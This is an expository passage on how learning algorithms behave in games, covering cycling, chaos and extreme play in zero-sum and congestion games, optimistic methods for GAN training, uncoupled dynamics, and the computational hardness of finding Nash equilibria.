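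The proof tracks each move's accumulated payoff instead of its probability. What a move earns depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so a set of starting points keeps the same volume over time and can't shrink to a single point. Another quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the differences between accumulated payoffs bounded. A set that keeps its volume inside a bounded region can't keep entering new parts of that region forever, so it has to come back. Henri Poincaré proved this last step in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

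In matching pennies under the replicator dynamics, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, where p and q are players A's and B's probabilities of heads. If A starts at 99% heads and B at 50%, then whenever B returns to 50%, A must be at either 99% or 1%.

The result also holds when the players use different rules from the family, and in networks of players who meet in zero-sum pairs. If no equilibrium uses every move, two players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep circling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player always plays one particular move in it. Throughout, each player's regret per unit of time shrinks as fast as 1/t.

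### When small errors grow

Real algorithms move in separate steps, which can change the volume. In the xy example, each step multiplies the area of any set of starting points by 1 + h². Cheung and Piliouras proved a similar result for multiplicative weights in two-player zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each player has a move that is best whatever the other does. As long as the learning rate ε is small enough and no probability gets too close to zero, each round multiplies the volume of a set of accumulated payoffs by at least 1 + cε², where the constant c depends on the game and on how small the probabilities get.

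Growing volume forces points apart. A flat region whose points all lie within a distance r of one another has an area of less than r². If its area grows exponentially, the distance between some of its points must do so too, even if they started almost together. The Lyapunov time, in which a small error doubles, is therefore at most of order 1/ε². In the xy example it is about 1.4/h², which is 139 steps for h = 0.1 and about 13,900 for h = 0.01. (*Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the volume argument to other kinds of game.)

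However, growing errors do not always ruin a forecast. In the xy example, an error grows only as fast as the spiral, so a forecast that is off by 1% at the start stays off by 1%. Matching pennies is harder to forecast because players further from equilibrium take longer to complete a cycle, so a small error about their distance turns into a growing error about their timing.

The theorem also concerns accumulated payoffs, and large differences between these can have almost no effect on behaviour. A player whose accumulated payoff is much higher for heads than for tails shows heads almost every time, and doubling that difference changes little. Expansion is also slower when these differences are large. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, the area grows by 1% per round when both players are at 50/50, but by only about 0.0016% when both show heads 99% of the time.

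Players do reach such extremes. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, proved that an expanding set cannot avoid them forever. In rock-paper-scissors, some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium of a third each lead both players to eventually choose a single move with probability close to 1. They then leave that state and return to similar ones infinitely often. Each of these states can last many rounds. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of a move can grow by a factor of at most exp(0.2) per round, so a move whose probability has fallen to one in a million needs at least 70 rounds to get back to 50%, even if it is the better move in every round.

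### What the average hides

In zero-sum games, the average of each player's strategies over time converges to equilibrium under these same learning rules. Textbooks often shorten this to say that the rules themselves converge. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most r. Then A's average earnings per round are at most r below what its best fixed move would have earned against B's average strategy, and the same holds for B. Because their earnings add up to zero, the most that A and B could gain by abandoning their average strategies is 2r in total. As regret shrinks, the two averages approach an equilibrium.

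Someone who runs the algorithms only to calculate an equilibrium can take the long-run average and discard the rest. But the average is a poor guide to what the players do on a given day. A player who swings between 99% and 1% heads has a long-run average of 50%, the same as one who tosses a fair coin every time. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing from one extreme to the other.

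Even the players' average position can fail to converge if nothing confines them. Gidel and colleagues show that it eventually diverges in the xy example when both players move at once. With h = 0.1, the average is about 0.26 from the equilibrium after 100 steps and about 1.4 after 1,000, when the players themselves are about 145 away.

### Looking ahead

Each player in the xy example reacts to the other's current position, although the other is about to move. If both could react to the positions they were about to reach, each step would divide the squared distance by 1 + h² instead of multiplying it. This requires knowing the next position in advance, but good approximations exist. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) credits the two main ones to Korpelevich (1976) and Popov (1980).

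Korpelevich's extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position:

```
trial x = x − h·y            trial y = y + h·x
new x   = x − h·(trial y)    new y   = y + h·(trial x)
```

From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the new point is (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴, which is 0.9901 here. After 100 steps, the distance has fallen from 1 to about 0.61.

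Popov's method, now usually called the optimistic method, avoids the second gradient calculation by assuming the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. The first player uses 2y − (previous y) in place of y, and the second uses 2x − (previous x) in place of x.

| Method, with h = 0.1 and a start at distance 1 | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
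| Both move at once | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | varies | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | about 0.99 | 0.61 |

The extragradient method works only if both players look ahead. If only the second player does, it reacts to the trial position x − hy, which is where the first player then goes. This is the same as taking turns, so the pair circles for ever. The method also requires each player to know the other's trial position, so it suits a programmer who controls both. Rivals could run the optimistic method separately, because it uses only feedback from past rounds.

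Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found that the original method can settle without look-ahead. In one step the first player moves normally while the second applies the same rule backwards, and in the next step they swap roles. Each pair of steps multiplies both x and y by 1 − h², so the distance after 100 steps is again about 0.6. Shugart and Altschuler also proved that the original method fails on this problem if the step sizes are never negative, always equal for both players, or constant. The alternating scheme is a neat way to calculate an equilibrium, but competitors would be unlikely to adopt it, because each has to make its own result worse on every other step.

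### Image generators

Machine-learning researchers took up these methods in the late 2010s because generative adversarial networks were unstable to train. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a generator that learns only the average of some data. The generator adds an adjustable number θ to random noise, and the second network, the discriminator, scores each real or generated number by multiplying it by a weight w. If the true average is v, the discriminator adjusts w to raise w(v − θ) and the generator adjusts θ to lower it. This is the xy game with its equilibrium moved to θ = v.

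If the generated numbers are too low, the discriminator learns to treat higher numbers as real, and the generator raises its average, θ. When θ reaches the true average, v, the discriminator favours high numbers most strongly, so the generator overshoots. In simulations with two true averages, 3 and 4, Daskalakis and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent kept circling while the optimistic method settled on the right answer. Three popular fixes (momentum, a penalty on steep gradients and extra training for the discriminator) narrowed the cycle without removing it. The optimistic method still worked with gradients estimated from random samples, as long as the samples were reasonably large.

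Averaging helps little with real networks. The guarantee for averages relies on a simple loss shape that deep networks lack, so averaging the weights of many good networks may produce one that performs badly. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the latest position converges under the optimistic method when the loss is bilinear, like xy, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that it does so exponentially fast with a fixed step size. However, real image generators don't have bilinear losses. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycling also occurs for a large class of more complicated losses.

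Optimistic methods brought modest practical gains. On a standard collection of small photographs, Daskalakis and colleagues improved the quality score of a common training algorithm by adding optimism, and Gidel and colleagues reported gains of 4–6% over an earlier result on two measures of quality. Cheung and Piliouras caution that optimistic methods can stabilise points that are not solutions of the game.

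### Which games settle, and how fast

The optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, but it may take a very long time. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the delay to equilibria that use some move only rarely. Play then spends many rounds near the extremes, where changes in accumulated payoffs barely alter the strategies and the optimistic correction has little effect. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with 1/δ. Cai and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two moves per player in which play is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds.

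The newest result, from *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), covers games with more than two players. In harmonic games, the changes in payoff that players would get from switching moves, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, if both coins show heads, A would lose 2 by switching and B would gain 2. The paper proves that, under a mild further condition, both the optimistic and extragradient versions of follow the regularised leader approach an equilibrium at a steady exponential rate. It also proves that in harmonic games made up of two-player interactions, the ordinary version moves away from equilibrium exponentially until it nears the extremes.

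This theorem assumes that every player uses the method and sees what each of its moves would have earned on average. It also covers only step sizes of at most 1/880. With a step size that small, the players in the xy example would need about a million steps to halve their distance from the equilibrium. The limit may be much stricter than necessary, since the xy example settles even with h = 0.1.

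Optimism is not safer in every game. Cheung and Piliouras found that the roles reverse in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. There, ordinary multiplicative weights shrinks the volume of accumulated payoffs, while the optimistic version expands it and is chaotic. Being driven to extremes is less worrying in these games because partners often do best by settling on definite moves. But a designer who doesn't know whether an algorithm will meet rivals or partners can't tell in advance which version will be more stable.

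## How common is chaos, and what can still be forecast?

Two learning players can behave chaotically in rock-paper-scissors even when they adjust smoothly. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 for a zero-sum version of the game in which players follow the replicator dynamics. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* describes each player's strategy with two numbers, because the third probability follows from them, so the two players' joint state has four dimensions. One quantity stays constant along each path, as in matching pennies, so play stays on a three-dimensional surface, and three is the fewest dimensions in which smooth chaos can occur.

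Sato's game has both chaotic and regular paths. According to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), the two kinds are finely interwoven, and nobody can say in advance which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point. But this is one small game, and it might be a special case.

### Random games with fifty moves

To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Their two players, Alice and Bob, have 50 moves each. A strategy is 50 probabilities that add up to one, so 49 numbers describe each player and 98 describe the state. A computer draws the payoffs once, and they stay fixed while the players learn by this rule:

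```
new Q(i) = (1 − α) · Q(i) + [average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy]
p(i)     = exp(β · Q(i)) / [sum over all moves k of exp(β · Q(k))]
```

Q(i) is a running score for move i, and p(i) is the probability of playing it. The intensity of choice, β, sets how strongly a better score raises a move's probability. The memory loss, α, sets how fast old results fade. If α is 1, only the latest round counts. If α is 0.01, a result from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. If α is 0, all rounds count equally, and the rule is multiplicative weights with learning rate β. Experimental economists use a more general rule, called experience-weighted attraction, to describe how people learn in games.

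Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between Alice's payoffs and Bob's. At −1 the game is zero-sum, and at 0 the payoffs are unrelated. With β fixed at 0.01, play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It usually failed to settle when the payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories. Between these conditions, Galla and Farmer found limit cycles and chaos of varying complexity. Some runs stayed irregular for a long time and then suddenly settled at a fixed point, so even a long record of irregular play doesn't prove that the irregularity will last.

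The most complex chaos appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 with almost no forgetting. Galla and Farmer said they did not understand why. In one such run, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then briefly became high. They also calculated the boundary between games that settle and games that don't when the number of moves is infinite. When learning is slow enough to treat as continuous, the boundary depends on memory only through the ratio α/β.

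In the chaotic runs, the players' total payoff changed little from round to round for long stretches, then went through bursts of large changes. Very large changes were also more common than under a bell curve. Financial prices show both patterns, and Galla and Farmer suggest that markets may have them simply because they are complicated games. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because the model has no prices, orders or news, and other mechanisms could produce similar bursts. Bursts do not need an outside shock, though, since nothing random happened in these runs after the computer had drawn the game's payoffs.

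### Why forgetting calms a zero-sum game

Galla and Farmer found zero-sum games the easiest to stabilise in these simulations, while Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights is chaotic in almost all two-player zero-sum games. The two results need not conflict, because the proof applies to players with full memory and the players in the stable simulations forgot quickly.

Matching pennies shows how much difference this makes. Let u be the logarithm of A's odds of showing heads, and v the same for B, so that both are zero at 50/50. Close to that point, the rule becomes approximately

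```
new u = (1 − α)·u + β·v
new v = (1 − α)·v − β·u
```

These steps have the same form as those in the xy game with penalties, so forgetting works like friction. Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − α)² + β². With full memory the players spiral outwards, but if β is 0.1, forgetting just over 0.5% of the past each round is enough to make them spiral inwards. With the smaller β that Galla and Farmer used, 0.005% would be enough.

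Forgetting shrinks the differences between the scores, which pulls every strategy towards equal probabilities. Players who forget settle where this pull balances the pull of the payoffs. That point is not exactly a Nash equilibrium, except in symmetrical cases like this one.

### More players, and loops of best replies

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated which learning parameters lead players to settle at a stable fixed point in random games with very many moves. They found that the range of these parameters shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

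Neither set of simulations shows which feature of a game keeps play from settling. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for the cause in loops of best replies like the four-step loop in matching pennies. A large game can contain several such loops as well as pure equilibria, where both players are making their best reply. Pangallo and colleagues estimate how often play will fail to settle by dividing the number of moves each player uses in loops by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one loop in which each player uses two moves scores 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

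Pangallo and colleagues tested this score on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, starting each game from 100 different points. The six learning rules included reinforcement learning, the replicator dynamics and a rule that anticipates the opponent's next move. For every rule, the score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often play failed to settle. They then replaced each best reply's payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0. The correlation became almost perfect for all the rules except fictitious play, so most of the remaining error came from the sizes of the payoffs.

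The score is less reliable for single games. Play sometimes failed to settle in games without loops, and sometimes reached a mixed equilibrium in games with only loops. The rules also differed considerably in which games they settled in.

Loops quickly become common as games grow. When each player has two moves, their best replies can be arranged in 16 ways. Two of these form a loop, so an eighth of random games with unrelated payoffs contain one. Pangallo and colleagues found loops in over 97% of games with ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7.

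*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) reports that two players with two moves each behave chaotically only if the game has a loop and both players adapt quickly. Even then the motion is close to a regular cycle, unlike the nearly random behaviour that Galla and Farmer found with 50 moves.

### Roads that overshoot

Loops of best replies cannot explain chaos in congestion games, because drivers who move one at a time always lower the potential. The trouble there comes from many drivers moving at once. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study a large population that chooses between two roads, with the delay on each road proportional to its traffic. If everyone uses multiplicative weights, the share x of drivers on the first road changes from day to day as follows:

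```
new x = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a·(x − b)))
```

Here b is the share at equilibrium. The parameter a is the population size multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The equilibrium attracts every starting point between 0 and 1 when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), and repels nearby points when a is above that.

Suppose the roads are identical, so that b is one half and the limit is 8. Each driver has a learning rate of 0.01, and the delay on a road is half the number of cars on it. With 400 drivers, a is 4. If 60% of them take the first road today, about 50.1% will take it tomorrow, and the traffic soon settles. With 1,200 drivers, a is 12, and the share on the first road goes from 60% to 31%, 81%, 9% and 93% on successive days, eventually alternating between about 7% and 93%. The drivers learn in the same way in both cases, but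 the delays are three times as large with 1,200 drivers, so each driver reacts three times as strongly.

When the roads are identical, nothing worse than this alternation occurs. When one road is better than the other, raising a can produce cycles of two days, then four days, and eventually chaos. Piliouras and colleagues also found chaos on two unequal roads when drivers used a form of gradient descent instead of multiplicative weights. They note that chaos persists when groups of drivers learn at different rates.

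However, the proofs of chaos in these games use the definition based on paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. This definition is weak because the starting points of such paths can be so rare that a random starting point is almost never one of them. If b is a fraction such as 2/5 and a is large enough, the system is chaotic by this definition, yet almost every starting point leads to a five-day cycle in which nearly everyone crowds on to the first road on two of the days.

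Regular patterns can also be very inefficient. In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues proved this for two identical roads on which the delay grows as the traffic to the power p. The best outcome is an even split, which is also the equilibrium. Once a passes a limit that depends on p, almost all starting points lead to a two-day alternation. As a grows further, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, so that road carries almost twice the traffic it would in an even split. The average total delay therefore approaches 2ᵖ times the best possible, which is 16 times if p is 4.

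By contrast, the price of anarchy for these two roads is 1 whatever the value of p, because it compares the average delay at equilibrium with the best possible, and here the two are equal. Even in the worst road networks whose delays are polynomials of degree p, it grows only about as fast as p divided by its logarithm. The 2ᵖ figure is a limit for very strong reactions, and moderate reactions cause less delay. In the example with 1,200 drivers, where p is 1, the average delay is about 1.74 times the best possible. Piliouras and colleagues sometimes call this outcome chaotic, but it is easy to forecast because it repeats every two days.

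In principle, the drivers could prevent it by learning more slowly. But their learning rate would have to fall in inverse proportion to the population raised to the power p, so if p = 3, doubling the traffic would require cutting the rate to an eighth. Drivers who react only to their own delays have no obvious way to know this.

### Forgetful drivers and fearful ones

Memory loss has two opposite effects in the road model. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) adds a memory loss σ to the same model. The second column below gives the value of a at which traffic on identical roads stops settling. The third gives the range of equilibrium shares for which traffic ends in a two-day cycle when a is very large. Outside that range, the system is chaotic by the definition above.

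| Memory loss σ | Identical roads stop settling at a = | Two-day cycle at very large a if b is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | exactly 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 7 | between 0.43 and 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 6 | between 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | anywhere between 0 and 1 |

So forgetting can replace chaos with a simple cycle, but it also makes the equilibrium unstable sooner. In matching pennies it only helped, because the players were circling the equilibrium, whereas drivers overshoot it. On identical roads, a small deviation from an even split is multiplied each day by 1 − σ − a/4, where 1 − σ is the share of the past that drivers retain and a/4 is their reaction to the latest delays. With a = 7 and full memory (σ = 0), the multiplier is −0.75, so traffic swings between the roads but settles. With σ = 0.5 it is −1.25, and the swings grow because drivers retain less of their old habit to offset their reaction.

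Fear of rare events can also give the system memory. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026), one of the two roads carries a small risk of a severe disruption, such as a major accident, and the risk rises with traffic. Drivers share a belief about this risk and each day move it part of the way towards the current risk. They then magnify it and add it to the expected delay. With the paper's main settings, the risk is at most about one in a thousand, but fear of it cuts the equilibrium share of drivers on that road from 30% to about 20%.

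The delay between traffic and belief creates new kinds of behaviour. For some learning rates, a stable equilibrium coexists with two separate chaotic patterns. The drivers' starting point determines which of the three they reach, and the boundaries between the sets of starting points are fractal, so a tiny difference can change the outcome. At very high learning rates, the traffic becomes periodic again. No disruption occurs in these simulations, because beliefs follow the probability of a disruption. The results therefore cover the fear of extreme events but not the effect of experiencing them.

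### Forecasts that survive

Exact forecasts for distant days fail in all the chaotic cases, but long-run averages can be easy to predict. On the roads with full memory, each day's update changes the logarithm of x/(1 − x) by −a(x − b). This logarithm stays within fixed bounds, so the daily differences between x and b average to zero over the long run. The average share on the first road is therefore b, whether the traffic settles, cycles or is chaotic. The average delay on each road also equals its equilibrium value, because delay is proportional to the road's share of traffic. Metaxas and Sapsis proved that the average share and belief in their model also converge to equilibrium.

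The average total delay is different, because crowded days cost more than quiet days save. With N drivers it is

```
average total delay = N² · [b(1 − b) + average of (x − b)²]
```

The second term measures how far the traffic swings. Multiplied by N, it is also each driver's long-run regret per day. In the example with 1,200 drivers, the first term is 0.25 and the second is about 0.184, and dividing the second by the first gives the 74% excess. To calculate the second term for chaotic traffic, Bielawski and colleagues use a natural invariant measure, a distribution that gives the fraction of time the traffic spends in each range of x. The same distribution applies to a sizeable set of starting points, so they can find the averages without following a particular path.

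The method has limits even on two roads. With a = 26 and b = 0.3868, some starting points lead to a four-day cycle and others to a six-day one. For certain values of a between 27 and 27.01, two separate chaotic patterns coexist, each with its own distribution. A forecaster then has to know which pattern the starting point leads to, because the average cost may differ between the two. Small errors in a or b can also matter. Bielawski and colleagues mapped a range of b narrower than 0.00005 and found several combinations of cycles within it. Extending the method to games with more dimensions remains an open problem.

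In games with stable cycles, the order of events can be easier to forecast than the averages. Biggar and Papadimitriou study cycles such as the one Lloyd Shapley discovered in 1964 in a game with three moves per player. Under fictitious play, the players pass through six of the nine combinations of moves in a fixed order, and each stage lasts longer than the one before. If a two-player cycle has more than four combinations and the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, the average strategies never converge. In such games, the long-run average therefore fails as a forecast, although it is the safest one for road traffic.

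Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in February 2026 that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics, a close relative of fictitious play, exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics. They also give a stability test that a computer can run quickly on any proposed cycle. No calculation is necessary if no player can gain by leaving a cycle like Shapley's for a combination outside it, because such a cycle is stable whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Finding a stable cycle in a large game may still be hard, because being able to test one cycle quickly does not guarantee a quick way to search through all of them.

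For systems that nobody can analyse in this way, a forecaster could look for past moments that resemble the present and see what followed. Galla and Farmer expect this to work for cycles and low-dimensional chaos, but not for high-dimensional chaos. If we divide each dimension into ten intervals, three dimensions give 1,000 boxes, and the system will soon return to most of the boxes it visits. Twenty dimensions give 10²⁰ boxes, and a close match may never turn up. Galla and Farmer conjecture that this makes some games unlearnable, whatever learning rule the players use, but they have not proved it.

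Successful forecasts may also change the behaviour they predict. A player who noticed an opponent's regular cycle could exploit it, and the cycle might then disappear. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* suggests that this would not always restore order, since forecasting takes resources and several forecasters reacting to one another can produce complicated behaviour.

### How far random games resemble real ones

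The finding that most random games are unstable may not hold for real markets. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large random networks of predators and prey tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, which suggests that they are not typical of random ones, and ecologists have spent decades trying to explain why. People design the rules of auctions, road networks and markets, so these may also differ from random games, with fewer loops than chance would produce. Pangallo and colleagues leave this open and treat random games as a baseline from which real ones may differ.

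Experiments suggest that people's play could be chaotic, but the evidence is limited. Galla and Farmer estimate from pooled experiments that the ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice is about 0.03, which could put players in or near the chaotic range if the game is not zero-sum. However, the ratio varied a lot between games, and the experiments offered only a few moves. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) paired people at random for repeated rounds in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* and observed persistent cycles in the choices of the whole group. These cycles contradict the prediction that people will randomise, but they are not evidence of chaos.

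The road models also assume that drivers know yesterday's delay on both roads, including the one they did not take, and that the roads and the number of drivers never change. Real drivers have habits and appointments that keep many of them from switching, which would weaken the overshoot. Overshoot is a greater danger when thousands of people run the same software with the same settings, because every copy reacts to the same information at the same time.

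## Can anyone work out in advance where the joint system will end up?

Long-run averages can be predictable even when the path is chaotic, but a forecaster may want to know where the path itself ends. The traditional shortcut is to calculate the game's Nash equilibrium and assume that the players will eventually reach it. This can fail for four reasons. First, the players may know too little about one another to find the equilibrium. Second, calculating it may take too long, even with complete information. Third, the set of equilibria may have a shape that prevents any smooth rule from converging to it from every starting point. Fourth, in some games, no algorithm can determine whether play will ever reach a given set of states, even when the starting point is known exactly.

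### What players don't know about each other

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Competing firms often have to adjust this way because they can see a rival's prices but not its costs. Replicator dynamics and best-response play are both uncoupled.

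Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rules in a broad class can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with only one equilibrium. The theorem applies whether or not the rules are sensible or selfish.

One of their examples has three players, A, B and C, who each show heads or tails. A earns 1 for differing from B, B for differing from C, and C for differing from A, while matching earns 0. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads 50% of the time. If C instead earns 1.04 when it shows heads and A shows tails, A must show heads about 51% of the time at equilibrium, because only this makes C indifferent between heads and tails. B and C stay at 50%. A's own payoffs are unchanged, so A cannot tell the two games apart.

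In the changed game, A must stay at 51% when B and C are at 50%, because that is the equilibrium. A's rule receives the same information in the original game, so A must stay at 51% there too, even though 51% is wrong. The same argument works for any other probability close to 50%, so A never corrects a small error while B and C are at 50%. The same is true of B and C when the other two are at 50%.

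An equilibrium can attract nearby states only if a small cloud of them shrinks. The rate at which the cloud's volume changes is the sum of three numbers, one for each player, measuring how that player's movement responds to its own position. All three are zero at the equilibrium, so the volume does not shrink and the equilibrium cannot attract nearby states. A similar argument about volume explains why play in zero-sum games keeps returning close to where it started.

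The theorem assumes smooth rules without randomness, players who react only to the current state, and an exponentially fast approach once play is near the equilibrium. It concerns guarantees that hold across a whole family of games, so a particular uncoupled rule may still work well in many of them. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games among the exceptions, because each player's payoffs reveal the opponent's. The success of optimistic methods in such games therefore does not contradict the theorem.

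Uncoupled rules can also reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal gives each player a recommended move and no player gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is the usual example of such a signal.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players can reach a pure equilibrium, if there is one, by remembering the last two rounds and sometimes choosing at random. A player can repeat its move if no player changed moves between those rounds and its own move was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. According to *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014), remembering only the latest round is not enough for every game with two players and three moves each.

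But this is a blind search. Ten players with two moves each have 1,024 combinations, and if only one is an equilibrium, hitting it twice in a row takes about a million rounds. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in the worst case any uncoupled procedure, however clever, needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two moves and they need only get close to equilibrium.

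The problem remains even when each algorithm anticipates the others' movements. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games with the same equilibrium. An anticipatory version of the replicator dynamics can reach it in one game but not in the other.

### What takes too long to calculate

Even if everyone's payoffs are public, Nash's theorem gives no quick way to find an equilibrium. The theorem's proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous way of moving the points of a solid ball around inside it leaves at least one point where it was, but it does not identify that point. Farina notes in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that nobody knows a proof of Nash's theorem for general games that avoids Brouwer's.

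Computer scientists describe the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. These problems are like looking for a dead end in a building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance, and a short program computes which rooms are next to the one you are in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because it would need an extra entrance. The number of rooms is finite, so if you keep walking, you must eventually reach a dead end. But if each room's label has 100 binary digits, there may be about 10³⁰ rooms on the way. The problem is to find a dead end without walking the whole route.

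Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to a class of problems called PPAD and is as hard as any of them. A computer can translate every problem in the class into this one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With three or more players, the result refers to finding a close approximation, since the exact probabilities may be irrational. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved it in 2005 for games with four or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended it to two. Most computer scientists believe that PPAD is different from P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

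The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also limits learning, because a computer can simulate the learning rules. If the rules were quick to compute and always came very close to an equilibrium within a reasonable number of steps, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. So unless P = PPAD, rules that are quick to compute must, in some games, take too long to get that close or never do so.

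A forecaster might settle for a rougher approximation. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one where no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. At 0.31, a player might still gain almost a third of the whole payoff range by switching, so there is little reason to expect players to stay at such an equilibrium.

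Deng and colleagues also proved that for any ε below 1, there is some number of players for which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm always succeeds. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH, which holds that the corridor problem takes nearly exponential time. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a better-known assumption about logic puzzles. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported algorithms save too little time to contradict PPAD-ETH directly.

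All these results concern the hardest games, which computer scientists construct deliberately. A game between two sellers with ten prices each is small enough to solve. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time, so even large ones are easy to solve.

An equilibrium can also be easy to calculate but a poor forecast. When drivers choose between two identical roads, the equilibrium is an even split, but traffic may not settle there if too many drivers switch to the emptier road at once.

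### When the equilibria form a ring

The third obstacle would remain even if players had complete information and unlimited computing power. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found it in this game, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
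| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top/Left is an equilibrium. The column player also earns 1 from Right, so Top/Right is an equilibrium too, as is every mixture of the two columns. At Top/Right, the row player earns −1 from either Top or Middle, so it can shift to Middle/Right in the same way. Four more shifts lead through Middle/Centre, Bottom/Centre and Bottom/Left back to Top/Left. The equilibria therefore form a closed ring with six sides.

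This game has a ring of equilibria, but the set of all possible strategy pairs is a solid region without holes. If all the other points of a flat disc flow outwards to the rim, the centre must stay where it is, because its neighbours move in every direction and moving it with any one of them would tear the disc. Milionis and colleagues proved that a ring of equilibria causes the same problem in the four-dimensional space of this game. If a smooth rule draws nearby play to the whole ring, there must be some starting points from which play does not converge to the ring.

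Convergence here has a strong definition, which requires the recurring states to be exactly the equilibria. A state is recurring if the players can return to it with the help of arbitrarily tiny nudges along the way. A rule that takes the players straight to Top/Left from anywhere would bring them to an equilibrium, but it fails this test because it makes them leave every other equilibrium.

The game is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Small random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly break the ties and leave a few isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues showed that every non-degenerate game has a rule that passes their test.

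The problem is harder to avoid with approximate equilibria. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most about 0.09, the approximate equilibria of this game form a thickened ring. For smaller values of ε, the same is true of every game with sufficiently similar payoffs, and these games make up a non-negligible fraction of all games. But the test now requires that every approximate equilibrium recurs and that nothing else does, which is more than most forecasters need. The theorems do not cover rules that use randomness or memory.

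### Rules that exist but may be too hard to follow

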